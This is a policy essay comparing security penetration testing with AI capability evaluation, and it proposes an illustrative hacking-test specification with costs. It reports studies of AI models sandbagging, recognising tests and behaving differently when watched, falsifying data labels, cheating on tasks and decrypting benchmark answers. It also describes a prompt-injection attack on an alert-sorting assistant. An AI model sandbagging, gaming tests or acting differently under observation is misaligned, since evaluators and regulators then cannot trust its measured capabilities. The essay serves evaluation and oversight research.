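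AI models probably need reassessment more than smartcards do. Someone may publish a better scaffold, or token prices may fall so far that an amateur can afford a budget that only a company could have paid for a year earlier. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but the old test no longer shows what users can get from the model. A rule that required retesting only after the developer changed the model would not cover either case.

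Because retesting could delay urgent repairs, the certification rules also let a manufacturer with an approved patching process release a fix for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product. The manufacturer must submit the patch within five working days. An AI developer could likewise block a newly discovered jailbreak at once and have its safeguards retested afterwards.

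### Who sees the full evidence

A complete record of a successful attack would help the next attacker, so the security schemes give different readers different documents. Under EUCC, the laboratory and certification body can see confidential evidence, including source code where necessary. ENISA publishes a certification report that names the laboratory and gives the product's complete settings during the tests, and the 2025 amendment requires it to publish the manufacturer's security claims as well. Buyers can therefore see what the laboratory tested without getting instructions for an attack.

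McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar division for AI. Developers would leave dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. This would work well for elicitation because a developer could keep a prompt that produces weapons advice secret and still publish the number of prompts it tried.

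However, the statement would need some required contents, because a third party that had read two thousand transcripts and one that had read a four-page summary could both truthfully write that they had reviewed the evidence. The TLPT attestation avoids this problem by listing the documents examined and the functions left untested, and an AI institute could easily do the same.

STREAM lets developers and evaluators judge what is too sensitive to publish, so a developer might be tempted to withhold an embarrassingly small testing budget by claiming that disclosing it would be dangerous. Under the TLPT regulation, the authority's test managers can ask for sensitive details to be left out of the reports, but the bank can't cite secrecy to omit sections the law requires.

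## Where the comparison with AI models fails

Security testers developed their rules through work on networks, smartcards and banks. AI models differ from these targets in six important ways, and each difference weakens a particular rule. Some of these rules need only a small change, but AI evaluators need to replace others.

### Success comes in degrees

A single break-in proves that a network has a weakness, but AI systems behave less consistently. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a system's output can vary with the wording of a prompt, the sampling settings or the order in which it retrieves documents. They accept probabilistic evidence, but want reports to give the number of trials, the success rate and the exact conditions.

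The main example is an AI assistant that sorts a company's security alerts. An attacker plants text on a web page that the assistant will read, hoping to make it downgrade a serious alert. The testers first run the assistant without the planted text to confirm that it flags the alert as serious, then add the text and repeat the run many times. A single bad result would be weak evidence unless the consequences were severe and the route of attack was clear.

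This difference makes the *flag*, the target that bank testers either reach or miss, less informative. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in three runs out of ten. It has reached the flag, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. An attacker would need about 14 attempts on average at the lower rate and one or two at the higher rate.

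The penetration tester's standard of proof, a single captured flag, may still suit hacking, because a hacker who can keep trying needs only one success. It suits laboratory work much less well, because mistakes there take longer to discover and the model's reliability matters far more. Smartcard evaluators already deal with a mild version of this problem when they count how many cards an attack uses up.

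### A model may notice the test

The European Commission considers secrecy "of utmost importance" in a TLPT. Security staff who knew about a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the outcome. The bank therefore keeps its control team as small as possible and uses a code name that outsiders can't connect with the test. It may tell other employees only if it has compelling reasons and the authority's test managers agree beforehand.

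An AI evaluator can keep a test just as secret and still fail, because the model may recognise it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

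Even this measurement depended on elicitation, because questions that brought out one model's awareness could work badly on another. A fixed set of questions understated awareness by up to 0.08. Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, their results also don't show how often awareness of testing arises unprompted.

Other tests suggest that it happens often. *A Science of Scheming*, by the safety lab Apollo Research, summarises the lab's tests of new models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra mentioned being in a test in 41 to 51 per cent of samples. It falsified data labels in only 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days to test the model and the model showed awareness of being tested. Models can also notice a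 test without mentioning it. In June 2026, Anthropic described rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized".

Awareness can distort a result in either direction, as Li and colleagues explain.

| Type of test | How the model could look too safe | How it could look too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity (what it tends to do) | It behaves well because it expects someone to check | It behaves badly because it concludes that nothing in the test is real |
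| Capability (what it can do) | It underperforms on purpose | It exploits its knowledge of the test to get the answers |

Most of the published evidence is about propensity, while elicitation guidelines are about capability. However, there are examples of both underestimated and overestimated capability. In 2025, Apollo Research found evidence that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strategically underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes the opposite error. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, and in some runs Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

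### Whether noticing changes anything

A model could recognise every test and still behave normally. The best evidence for this is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved less safely in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but giving it a purpose for the test had a large effect. The correct purpose and a false one shifted the results in opposite directions.

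*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they said they were in a test. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise warns against treating awareness as a single trait. A high awareness score therefore doesn't by itself show that a test result is wrong.

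One newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, may be an exception. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. When a line was added saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

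The two results may be compatible. The added line told Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark, but it also hinted at what the benchmark measured, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the model's belief about a test's purpose was what mattered. If that is right, evaluators should worry most about tests whose purpose is obvious. These include many tests of dangerous capabilities, since it is hard to disguise the purpose of a question about, for example, growing a pathogen.

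Developers could settle much of this by measuring the effect on each model. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

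### Substitutes for secrecy

Evaluators can still try to hide the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the AI Security Institute simulated work inside an AI company so realistically that the four models it tested could not reliably tell the simulation from real use. Covert testing may therefore remain possible for a while. However, those models included Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models are generally better at spotting tests.

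AI evaluators also have an advantage over a bank's testers, because they can restart a model from exactly the same state, whereas a bank's security staff will remember an earlier attack. Evaluators can run the same task with no mention of testing, then with a notice that it is a test, and then with a false account of its purpose. If the scores stay the same, awareness of being tested probably matters little on that task.

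Another option is to retrain the model so that it stops underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team produced five models, some of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team tried to identify which ones. After 160 person-hours without retraining any models, the second team classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 person-hours, in which it was allowed to retrain them, it classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

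Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model. It also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. But someone trying to measure a dangerous ability mainly needs the higher score and doesn't have to determine why the first score was lower.

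*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports similar results on eleven models from adjusting the models' internal states. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms because of its own goals may resist elicitation more. Their tests also had clear right answers, whereas for a weapons task, evaluators may have no correct example to train on, or may think it too dangerous to write one.

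Retraining a model or measuring its internals requires more than a chat window. Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluators now need deeper access because models' awareness of being tested undermines question-and-answer tests. An evaluator limited to the first of Charnock's three access levels cannot retrain the model or measure its internals, and so may have neither secrecy nor a good substitute for it.

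Some developers look for sandbagging in transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a "lightweight" audit of 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. A grading model scored none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If that grader caught every case, the true rate would be below 0.4 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. But reading transcripts was one of the methods that did not work for Taylor's testers, so the audit is better evidence against clumsy sandbagging than against the skilful kind.

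### Attackers keep improving after the test

A tester measures a model with the techniques available that month, but other people can go on improving its performance for years. The AI Security Institute compares elicitation to a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation, which suggests how large those later gains might be.

The institute doesn't name its source, but the figures match those in a review that Davidson and colleagues published in December 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They express the benefit of each technique as a *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent on a test, and a new scaffold raises its score to 50 per cent. If the developer would have needed ten times as much training computation to reach 50 per cent without the scaffold, the scaffold has a gain of ten.

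Most of the techniques in the review had gains above five, and some had gains above twenty. The review used only published results. In the review, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, so many people who could never train such a model could afford to improve one.

If developers quadrupled their training computation every year, a fivefold gain would equal about 14 months of that growth, and a twentyfold gain about 26 months. A model could therefore pass a test today and, with better tools, perform like one from a year or two later.

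More recent experiments suggest that no single multiplier applies to every task. For example, the gains that McFadyen and colleagues got from larger token budgets differed greatly between benchmarks. They measured scores instead of equivalent training computation, so their results can't directly confirm or replace the 2023 range. Developers have also built some of the older techniques into their models since 2023, so adding those techniques after training presumably helps less.

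The comparison fails most for *reassessment* and the withdrawal of certificates. If attackers learn how to break a certified smartcard, a certification body can withdraw the certificate, and banks can stop issuing the card and replace those already in use. A developer can restrict or retire a model on its own servers. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, withdrawing its certificate only warns others against downloading them. Sinha and colleagues add that developers of open models face attackers with full access to the model's internals and can't mitigate a vulnerability after release.

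Testers can respond by trying to stay ahead of attackers. The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments could be a cheap way to forecast future abilities. If a skilled team gets a dangerous result with an expensive scaffold this year, amateurs may get it with a free one next year. These forecasts can still miss techniques that nobody has invented yet. A developer that plans to release weights therefore has reason to leave a wider safety margin than one that can take its model offline.

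### A capability is part of the product

The *remediation plan* that a bank writes after a TLPT works well for ordinary findings. If the testers find an old server with a known flaw, for example, the bank can plan to replace it by June. A dangerous capability rarely fits such a plan. If a model can help design a pathogen, the root cause may be that it learned biology, and customers are paying for that knowledge.

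Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, shows what developers do instead. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 is available to the public with filters that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. When a filter is triggered in Fable 5.1, a less capable model may take over the conversation.

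The capability is still there, so repeating the elicitation test would reveal it again. For a model like this, evidence that the fix works has to come from testing the safeguards, and an attack-potential score is more useful for that. Anthropic's filters will also keep blocking some harmless requests, which the company accepts in exchange for a wide safety margin on hacking.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues similarly conclude that, for their security assistant, "the remediation is not a single model patch". The company might label text from outside sources, limit the assistant's tools and require a person to approve any downgrade of a serious alert. A remediation plan would need several owners and completion dates, and testers would have to check the whole system again.

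Sinha and colleagues reply that conventional security also has flaws that nobody can patch, such as Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors. Another example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between networks and is inherently insecure but too entrenched to replace. The industry fixes particular exploits where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and surrounds the weak part with other defences, all of which AI developers can also do.

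The reply works well for jailbreaks, which nobody wants either. It works less well for knowledge that is both useful and dangerous. Chip makers would remove Spectre if they could, but a developer that removed all knowledge of virology from its model would have a worse product. Removal can also fail without anyone noticing. Taylor and colleagues warn that a shallow attempt to make a model forget something can leave the ability in place and teach the model to underperform. A retest might then wrongly confirm the fix.

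### Few records of real misuse

A bank's red team imitates attackers that investigators know something about. The threat intelligence report identifies the groups likely to target the bank and the scenarios they might follow. The intelligence provider can start from the authority's general description of threats to the country's financial sector, if one exists.

AI evaluators have much less to work with. Their records are best for hacking, where Sinha and colleagues note that there were already reports in 2025 of real attackers using AI for parts of their operations. For biological weapons, evaluators have few if any public cases from which to describe a typical AI-assisted attacker. Developers can see some attempted misuse in the logs of models they host, but nobody has comparable logs for models that people run on their own machines. The logs also can't show whether a person who got a dangerous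 answer went on to use it.

Without such records, researchers may imagine the wrong kind of attacker. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) observe in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. Sinha and colleagues mention a related criticism, that jailbreak researchers may put great effort into extracting information from a model that an attacker could find with a web search. They recommend detailed attacker profiles, based on intelligence and system logs and updated frequently.

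However, evaluators don't need a history of incidents for every device. Smartcard laboratories score an attack by the resources it takes, without predicting who will attempt it. The AI Security Institute similarly suggests imitating different attackers by varying their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computation. A test could therefore specify a biologist with no programming experience and a small budget, even if nobody has caught such a person misusing a model. The weakness is that someone has to choose those resources by judgement.

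### Harm to people outside the contract

In an ordinary penetration test, the client decides whether to fix a flaw or accept the risk, for example because the repair would cost more than the likely loss. Sinha and colleagues explain that security red-teaming has mainly dealt with harm to organisations, such as financial losses and damaged reputations. A client that will bear most of the loss can reasonably close a finding by accepting the risk.

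An AI developer can't so easily accept a risk on behalf of other people. If its model helps someone break into a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who never agreed to the test or saw its results. The developer gets most of the revenue from an early release, so its signature alone is weak evidence that the risk was worth taking.

This difference is smaller for TLPT than for a private test. A bank must choose which functions to test partly by their importance to the national and EU financial sectors, and must consider their symbolic or political status as well as their economic value. If a bank's payment system failed, it could harm people who were never its customers. The public authority that approves the scope therefore represents some of these outsiders and can insist on testing a function the bank would rather leave out.

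AI regulators could adopt that arrangement, but financial supervisors have an easier job because they know which banks and customers depend on a payment system. An AI model could harm people in a country where the developer has no office and the regulator has no authority.

### Is AI testing a branch of security testing?

Sinha and colleagues accept several of these differences but still treat AI red-teaming as a branch of security red-teaming. They argue that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness lies in the model or in the software around it. Parts that are safe on their own can become vulnerable in combination, and good controls can make a system secure even when its parts are not. Separate teams may miss both effects. Security testers have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and Sinha and colleagues expect them to adapt to AI too.

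They also want AI researchers to adopt the procedures used in computer security for telling other affected companies about a flaw. Researchers once found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models. OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability, which better coordination might have prevented.

Opponents of applying cybersecurity practices to AI think that AI is too different from ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues report that some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws, or separate reward programmes with different rules for testers. They cite a blog post from an AI security company for the argument that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure, so there may be a stronger version of that argument than the one they answer.

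Majumdar and colleagues take a third position, defining red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that is much broader than penetration testing. They trace it to the war games that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. In their view, a red team should start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired. They object to treating the work as a hunt for clever ways to break a model. But they also want AI teams to use cybersecurity's decades of experience with testing and reporting, so they disagree with Sinha more about the purpose of red-teaming than about its methods.

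The comparison with penetration testing is most convincing for safeguards and for agents with access to other systems. It fits capability elicitation less well because an elicitation team often has no defender to surprise and no intrusion to demonstrate. Requiring the team to imitate a realistic intruder at every step could weaken the test by ruling out retraining, which recovered hidden abilities in Taylor's experiments. The team can still agree on a budget, keep dated logs and let an outsider inspect them.

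## Proposed specifications for AI testing, and a worked example

Several organisations have proposed or begun drafting specifications for AI testing, but few of them state how much work a test requires.

### A call for stated resources

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for detailed specifications for "top-tier" red-teaming of AI companies. The testers would imitate intruders who want to steal a model's weights or sabotage its training. A specification might set the number of testers, their required expertise, how long they work, how much internal code they can see at the start and how complex their malware may be.

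These requirements would depend on the attacker. Gekker and colleagues use a scale that includes persistent criminal groups and, at the top, the best-resourced states. To imitate such a state, testers might start with an employee's login, access to the building and full knowledge of the system. Even then, Gekker and colleagues say, no commercial service can fully simulate that attacker.

They want specifications to state how many person-years of elite expertise and how large an operating budget a test requires. If the guidance is vague, a company can underfund the test, restrict the testers and still claim to have complied. But they propose no figures, and warn that some organisations may reject rules that are too rigid.

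A specification should also cover how to handle weaknesses that testers find but can't exploit in the time available. The equivalent in elicitation is a near miss, such as when a model finds a flaw in a program but can't write a working attack. If evaluators record only a failure, readers won't learn that a better scaffold or a human partner might supply the missing step.

Most of the proposal's requirements on staffing, budgets, starting access and levels of attacker would also apply to elicitation. Its permissions to use malware, deceive staff and physically break in would not, because those methods test a company's defences. The suggested repair deadlines, such as two weeks for an urgent flaw, would not apply either, since a developer usually can't remove a capability with a patch.

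### How experts ranked the proposal

Gekker and colleagues asked 14 experts at a workshop to rate possible projects for importance from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and took the average. Seven other experts estimated how hard each project would be, and the researchers counted existing work on it. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)].

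Red-teaming specifications scored 1.27 and came second in the published list of cost-effective projects. They would have come third if the list had included protocols for auditing AI companies, which scored 1.74 but appear in the list of important projects instead.

The average importance of red-teaming specifications was only 18, while every project in the top ten for importance scored above 35. With at most 14 raters, an average of 18 means no more than three gave the top mark. The experts also disagreed more than usual, with a standard deviation of 1.22 on the original five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.89 for all projects. The proposal ranks highly mainly because it looks cheap and few others are working on it. The formula's denominator is about 14 for this project and about 260 for a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, which ranked first for importance.

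Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and model evaluations to AI developers and governments. Two of the three co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the ranking method. The paper discloses these ties and acknowledges that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers look for bias. The ranking still deserves limited weight, but the argument for stating resources doesn't depend on it, because cheap payment-card tests show the same problem.

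### Questions and evidence

The 2024 question list from Feffer and colleagues covers the periods before, during and after a test. Beforehand, the organisers should decide how much risk is acceptable and whether someone else could reproduce the test. Afterwards, they should report how much time, computation, money and expert help it used. A reader could then compare the resources the team had with those it used.

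Such figures were rare at the time. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, organisers usually disclosed costs for crowdsourced testers, such as hourly pay, but not for teams of experts. Tests of dangerous capabilities rely mostly on experts, so the missing figures were more important.

In July 2026, Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed a way to connect penetration testing with AI red-teaming. They count an AI system as penetrated if an attacker can feasibly make it behave in a way that defeats one of its stated objectives, even if the attacker never breaks into a computer. Testers set the objectives, identify the model's relevant behaviour, list the ways an attacker could influence it, define failure, run scenarios and report the evidence. The report should include nine items. The proposal sets no minimum number of trials for an auditor to enforce, because the number depends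 on the system and the possible harm.

Their five possible outcomes are more useful than a simple pass or fail, and elicitation teams could adapt them.

| Outcome of the penetration test | Possible equivalent in elicitation |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | The model repeatedly completes the task without help |
| Conditional penetration | The model succeeds only with certain tools, fine-tuning or help |
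| Behavioural susceptibility | The model completes some dangerous steps but not the whole task |
| Non-security model failure | A fault in the test explains the result |
| No observed penetration | The model did not succeed at the stated level of effort |

Allahbakhsh and colleagues stress that the last outcome doesn't establish security in general.

### What the standards bodies are drafting

The closest international project is TS 42119-7, a technical specification on AI red-teaming. ISO/IEC, the joint programme of two international standards organisations, registered it in April 2025. It will give guidance on planning, carrying out and reporting red-team assessments of any kind of AI system. Its scope includes methods and documentation but not level of effort. In late August 2026, *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, still listed it as an approved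 work item, which is an early stage. A companion specification on the quality of text-generating systems will build on it, and ISO/IEC reports that a working group has prepared a draft.

Another working group, which maintains the Common Criteria standards, is extending them to AI. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026), one project applies attack potential to deep learning, and another adapts the criteria and the evaluators' manual to AI functions. The group planned to circulate both drafts for comment until the end of July 2026. It also asked experts to contribute more attack scenarios to the attack-potential project.

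That project won't produce a table for language models, however. ISO describes the project's subject as image recognition, for uses such as face recognition, self-driving cars and video surveillance, although people may apply it elsewhere. The table may suit attacks on cameras, but evaluators would have to recalibrate it for an attacker who spends three weeks writing prompts.

ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, has published EN 304 223, which sets basic cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. CADE reports that ETSI announced it on 15 January 2026, after national standards organisations had approved it. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, the standard encourages the use of independent testers with AI expertise and requires organisations to repeat their evaluations as systems change. HackerOne sells AI red-teaming, so it has a commercial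 interest in that reading. Wired-Gov reported in January that ETSI was still developing a companion document on how to assess compliance.

CEN, another European standards body, has a draft on AI cybersecurity. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal, such as protecting training data from tampering. Such criteria would help an auditor of safeguards but would be less useful for elicitation, since a model that nobody can tamper with may still be skilled at hacking.

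Governments are already working on AI testing before these standards are ready. The White House has completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking ability before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In the EU, a programme led by the consultancy Capgemini could result in mandatory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models (Woollacott, 2026, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*).

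### An illustrative specification for hacking ability

The specification below is an illustration. Nobody has adopted it, and an authority would have to adjust its numbers after trying it out.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a small criminal group break into a company's network. The evaluators have 100 short hacking tasks, which take a skilled person an hour each on average, and two simulated company networks, which take about 20 hours each to attack. They use 70 tasks and one network to improve their prompts, tools and scaffold, and reserve the other 30 tasks and the second network for the final score.

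| Clause | Security source | Record an auditor would inspect | Likeliest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Scope.** Test one named version without refusal training or filters, and allow tools and fine-tuning. An outside reviewer must approve every exclusion. | NIST template; TLPT | Signed scope; model version in the run logs | Exclude the tool that matters most |
| **2. Assumed attacker.** Three proficient hackers with three months and $40,000 for computation. | Common Criteria; TLPT threat intelligence | Attacker profile, with evidence for each figure | Choose an attacker who is too weak |
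| **3. Minimum effort.** Spend 200 person-days on elicitation. Give each run computation worth twice the human labour. Make five final runs per short task and ten on the network. | CSPN; TLPT | Timesheets, token logs and a dated price list | Count idle staff, or let the model repeat itself |
| **4. Stopping rule.** On the final short tasks, keep doubling the budget per run until a doubling brings no new success or the budget reaches four times the minimum. | Smartcard rules on extrapolation | The point in each run when the model succeeded | Use a poor scaffold, so that scores level off early |
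| **5. Team.** At least five people. Two have found serious software vulnerabilities, and two others have substantially raised a model's score in an earlier evaluation. | TLPT | CVs, earlier logs and timesheets | Name experts who hardly take part |
| **6. Help when stuck.** If three network runs fail at the same step, supply the missing item and continue. Report aided and unaided results separately. | TLPT leg-ups | Log of each request, approval and item supplied | Give help when few tokens remain |
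| **7. Records.** Keep every run, including discarded ones. Archive the model, scaffold and logs for five years after the model's retirement. | EUCC | Evaluators' logs, compared with server usage records | Make promising runs on an unlisted account |
| **8. Deviations.** Register the plan before testing. Record the reason for any change and get the reviewer's approval first. | TLPT; PTES | Dated plan and signed changes | Write a plan so loose that nothing departs from it |
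| **9. Sign-off.** The lead evaluator and a senior manager sign. The reviewer lists the evidence examined and may refuse an attestation. | TLPT; EUCC | Signatures, evidence list and any refusal | Show the reviewer only a summary |
| **10. Retest.** Repeat the test every six months, after a major change, or when $40,000 buys twice as many tokens. | EUCC | Version history and price list | Split a major change into several minor ones |

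Three full-time attackers would put in about 195 person-days over three months, so the evaluators' 200 person-days roughly match that. The rule on computation comes from METR. At $100 an hour, a 20-hour network attack costs $2,000 in human labour, so each run gets $4,000 of computation, and ten runs use up the attackers' $40,000.

The evaluators should spend that much on a single network because a criminal can spend a whole budget on one victim. Spreading the same money over dozens of tasks would give each one far less than a determined attacker would spend. Even if all ten runs fail, the model's true success rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To bring that limit below 5 per cent, the evaluators would need 59 failures in a row, which would cost $236,000.

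The stopping rule uses 150 runs, five on each of the 30 reserved tasks. If the true success rate rises by 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget, there is about a 10 per cent chance that doubling the budget will bring no new success and the test will end too soon. The risk is higher if the five runs on a task tend to fail together. In the AI Security Institute's data, scores on hacking tasks were still rising at the largest budget, so many tests would probably reach the upper limit and give only a lower bound.

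According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The sign-off should come from someone responsible for assurance, because the manager who owns the risk may also be under pressure to release the model. The Code also requires "appropriate" staff, money and computation for the people given these responsibilities. A clause on minimum effort would quantify this requirement for one kind of test.

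A developer can cheat most easily when choosing the attacker profile, because the other numbers depend on it. If the developer assumed one hacker working for a month, about 22 person-days would match the attacker's effort. The table therefore works only if a regulator, or another body with no stake in the release, sets the profile.

The team clause is the hardest to write well because CVs are only indirect evidence of skill. An accreditation body could eventually replace the requirement for earlier results with a test on password-locked models.

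### What the test would cost

This estimate assumes that the tasks and simulated networks already exist, that staff cost $100 an hour and work eight-hour days, and that each run uses its full budget. The numbers of tuning rounds and aided runs are guesses.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation staff | 200 person-days at $800 | $160,000 |
| Set-up, records and report | 40 person-days at $800 | $32,000 |
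| Outside reviewer | 10 person-days at $800 | $8,000 |
| Tuning on short tasks | 70 tasks, four rounds, $200 a run | $56,000 |
| Tuning on the practice network | 3 runs at $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Fine-tuning | Allowance | $10,000 |
| Final short tasks | 150 runs at $200 | $30,000 |
| Final network, unaided | 10 runs at $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Final network, aided | 5 runs at $4,000 | $20,000 |
| **Subtotal** | | **$368,000** |
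| Larger budgets under the stopping rule | 150 runs, up to $600 extra each | Up to $90,000 |
| **Total at the upper limit** | | **$458,000** |

Staff account for $200,000 of this and computation for $168,000 to $258,000. If specialists cost $200 an hour instead, the total would roughly double, because METR's rule ties most of the spending on computation to the cost of human labour. Building realistic networks from scratch could add much more.

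A leading developer could easily afford the test. Gekker and colleagues estimate that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even the higher total is less than 0.5 per cent of that. The delay may matter more, since five people need eight weeks to do 200 person-days of work. A developer that wants to release sooner could hire more people, but they would still need time to read failed runs and improve the scaffold.

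### Which clauses a small evaluator could not meet

A non-profit with three evaluators would have trouble with half the clauses.

- It would break the *team* clause at once because it has too few people.
- The *minimum effort* would take its whole staff more than 13 weeks, and it would also need at least $168,000 for computation.
- The *scope* would depend on the developer, which would have to supply a version without safeguards and allow fine-tuning.
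- Its *records* would be incomplete unless the developer shared the server usage data.
- The *retest* clause could require the same work again every six months.

A small team can meet the other clauses. It can register a plan, explain its deviations, log any help the model receives and apply the stopping rule to the runs its budget allows. It can also find an outside reviewer, though the reviewer's refusal to attest will have little effect unless a law or contract requires an attestation.

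The developer could pay for the computation, which would cut the minimum cost by almost half. It would then run the test on its own servers, so the agreement should include the EU Code's limits on storing and analysing the evaluators' inputs. Several small evaluators could form a joint team and share the reserved tasks, if they could keep those tasks secret.

A small evaluator could instead spend 25 person-days, the usual CSPN workload, and make ten runs on one network, for about $60,000. It could then report only on the model's ability to attack that network with that amount of preparation. Reducing the runs to three would save $28,000, but a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would have about a 34 per cent chance of failing all three, compared with about a 3 per cent chance of failing all ten.

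If regulators accepted only the full test, a few large firms might dominate the market, which would limit the choice of independent testers and could benefit companies such as Irregular. Having several levels of testing would reduce this problem. Each level would correspond to a particular attacker and the resources needed to imitate it, as in the proposal by Gekker and colleagues. A small evaluator could qualify for a lower level and would have to state that level beside every negative result in its report.
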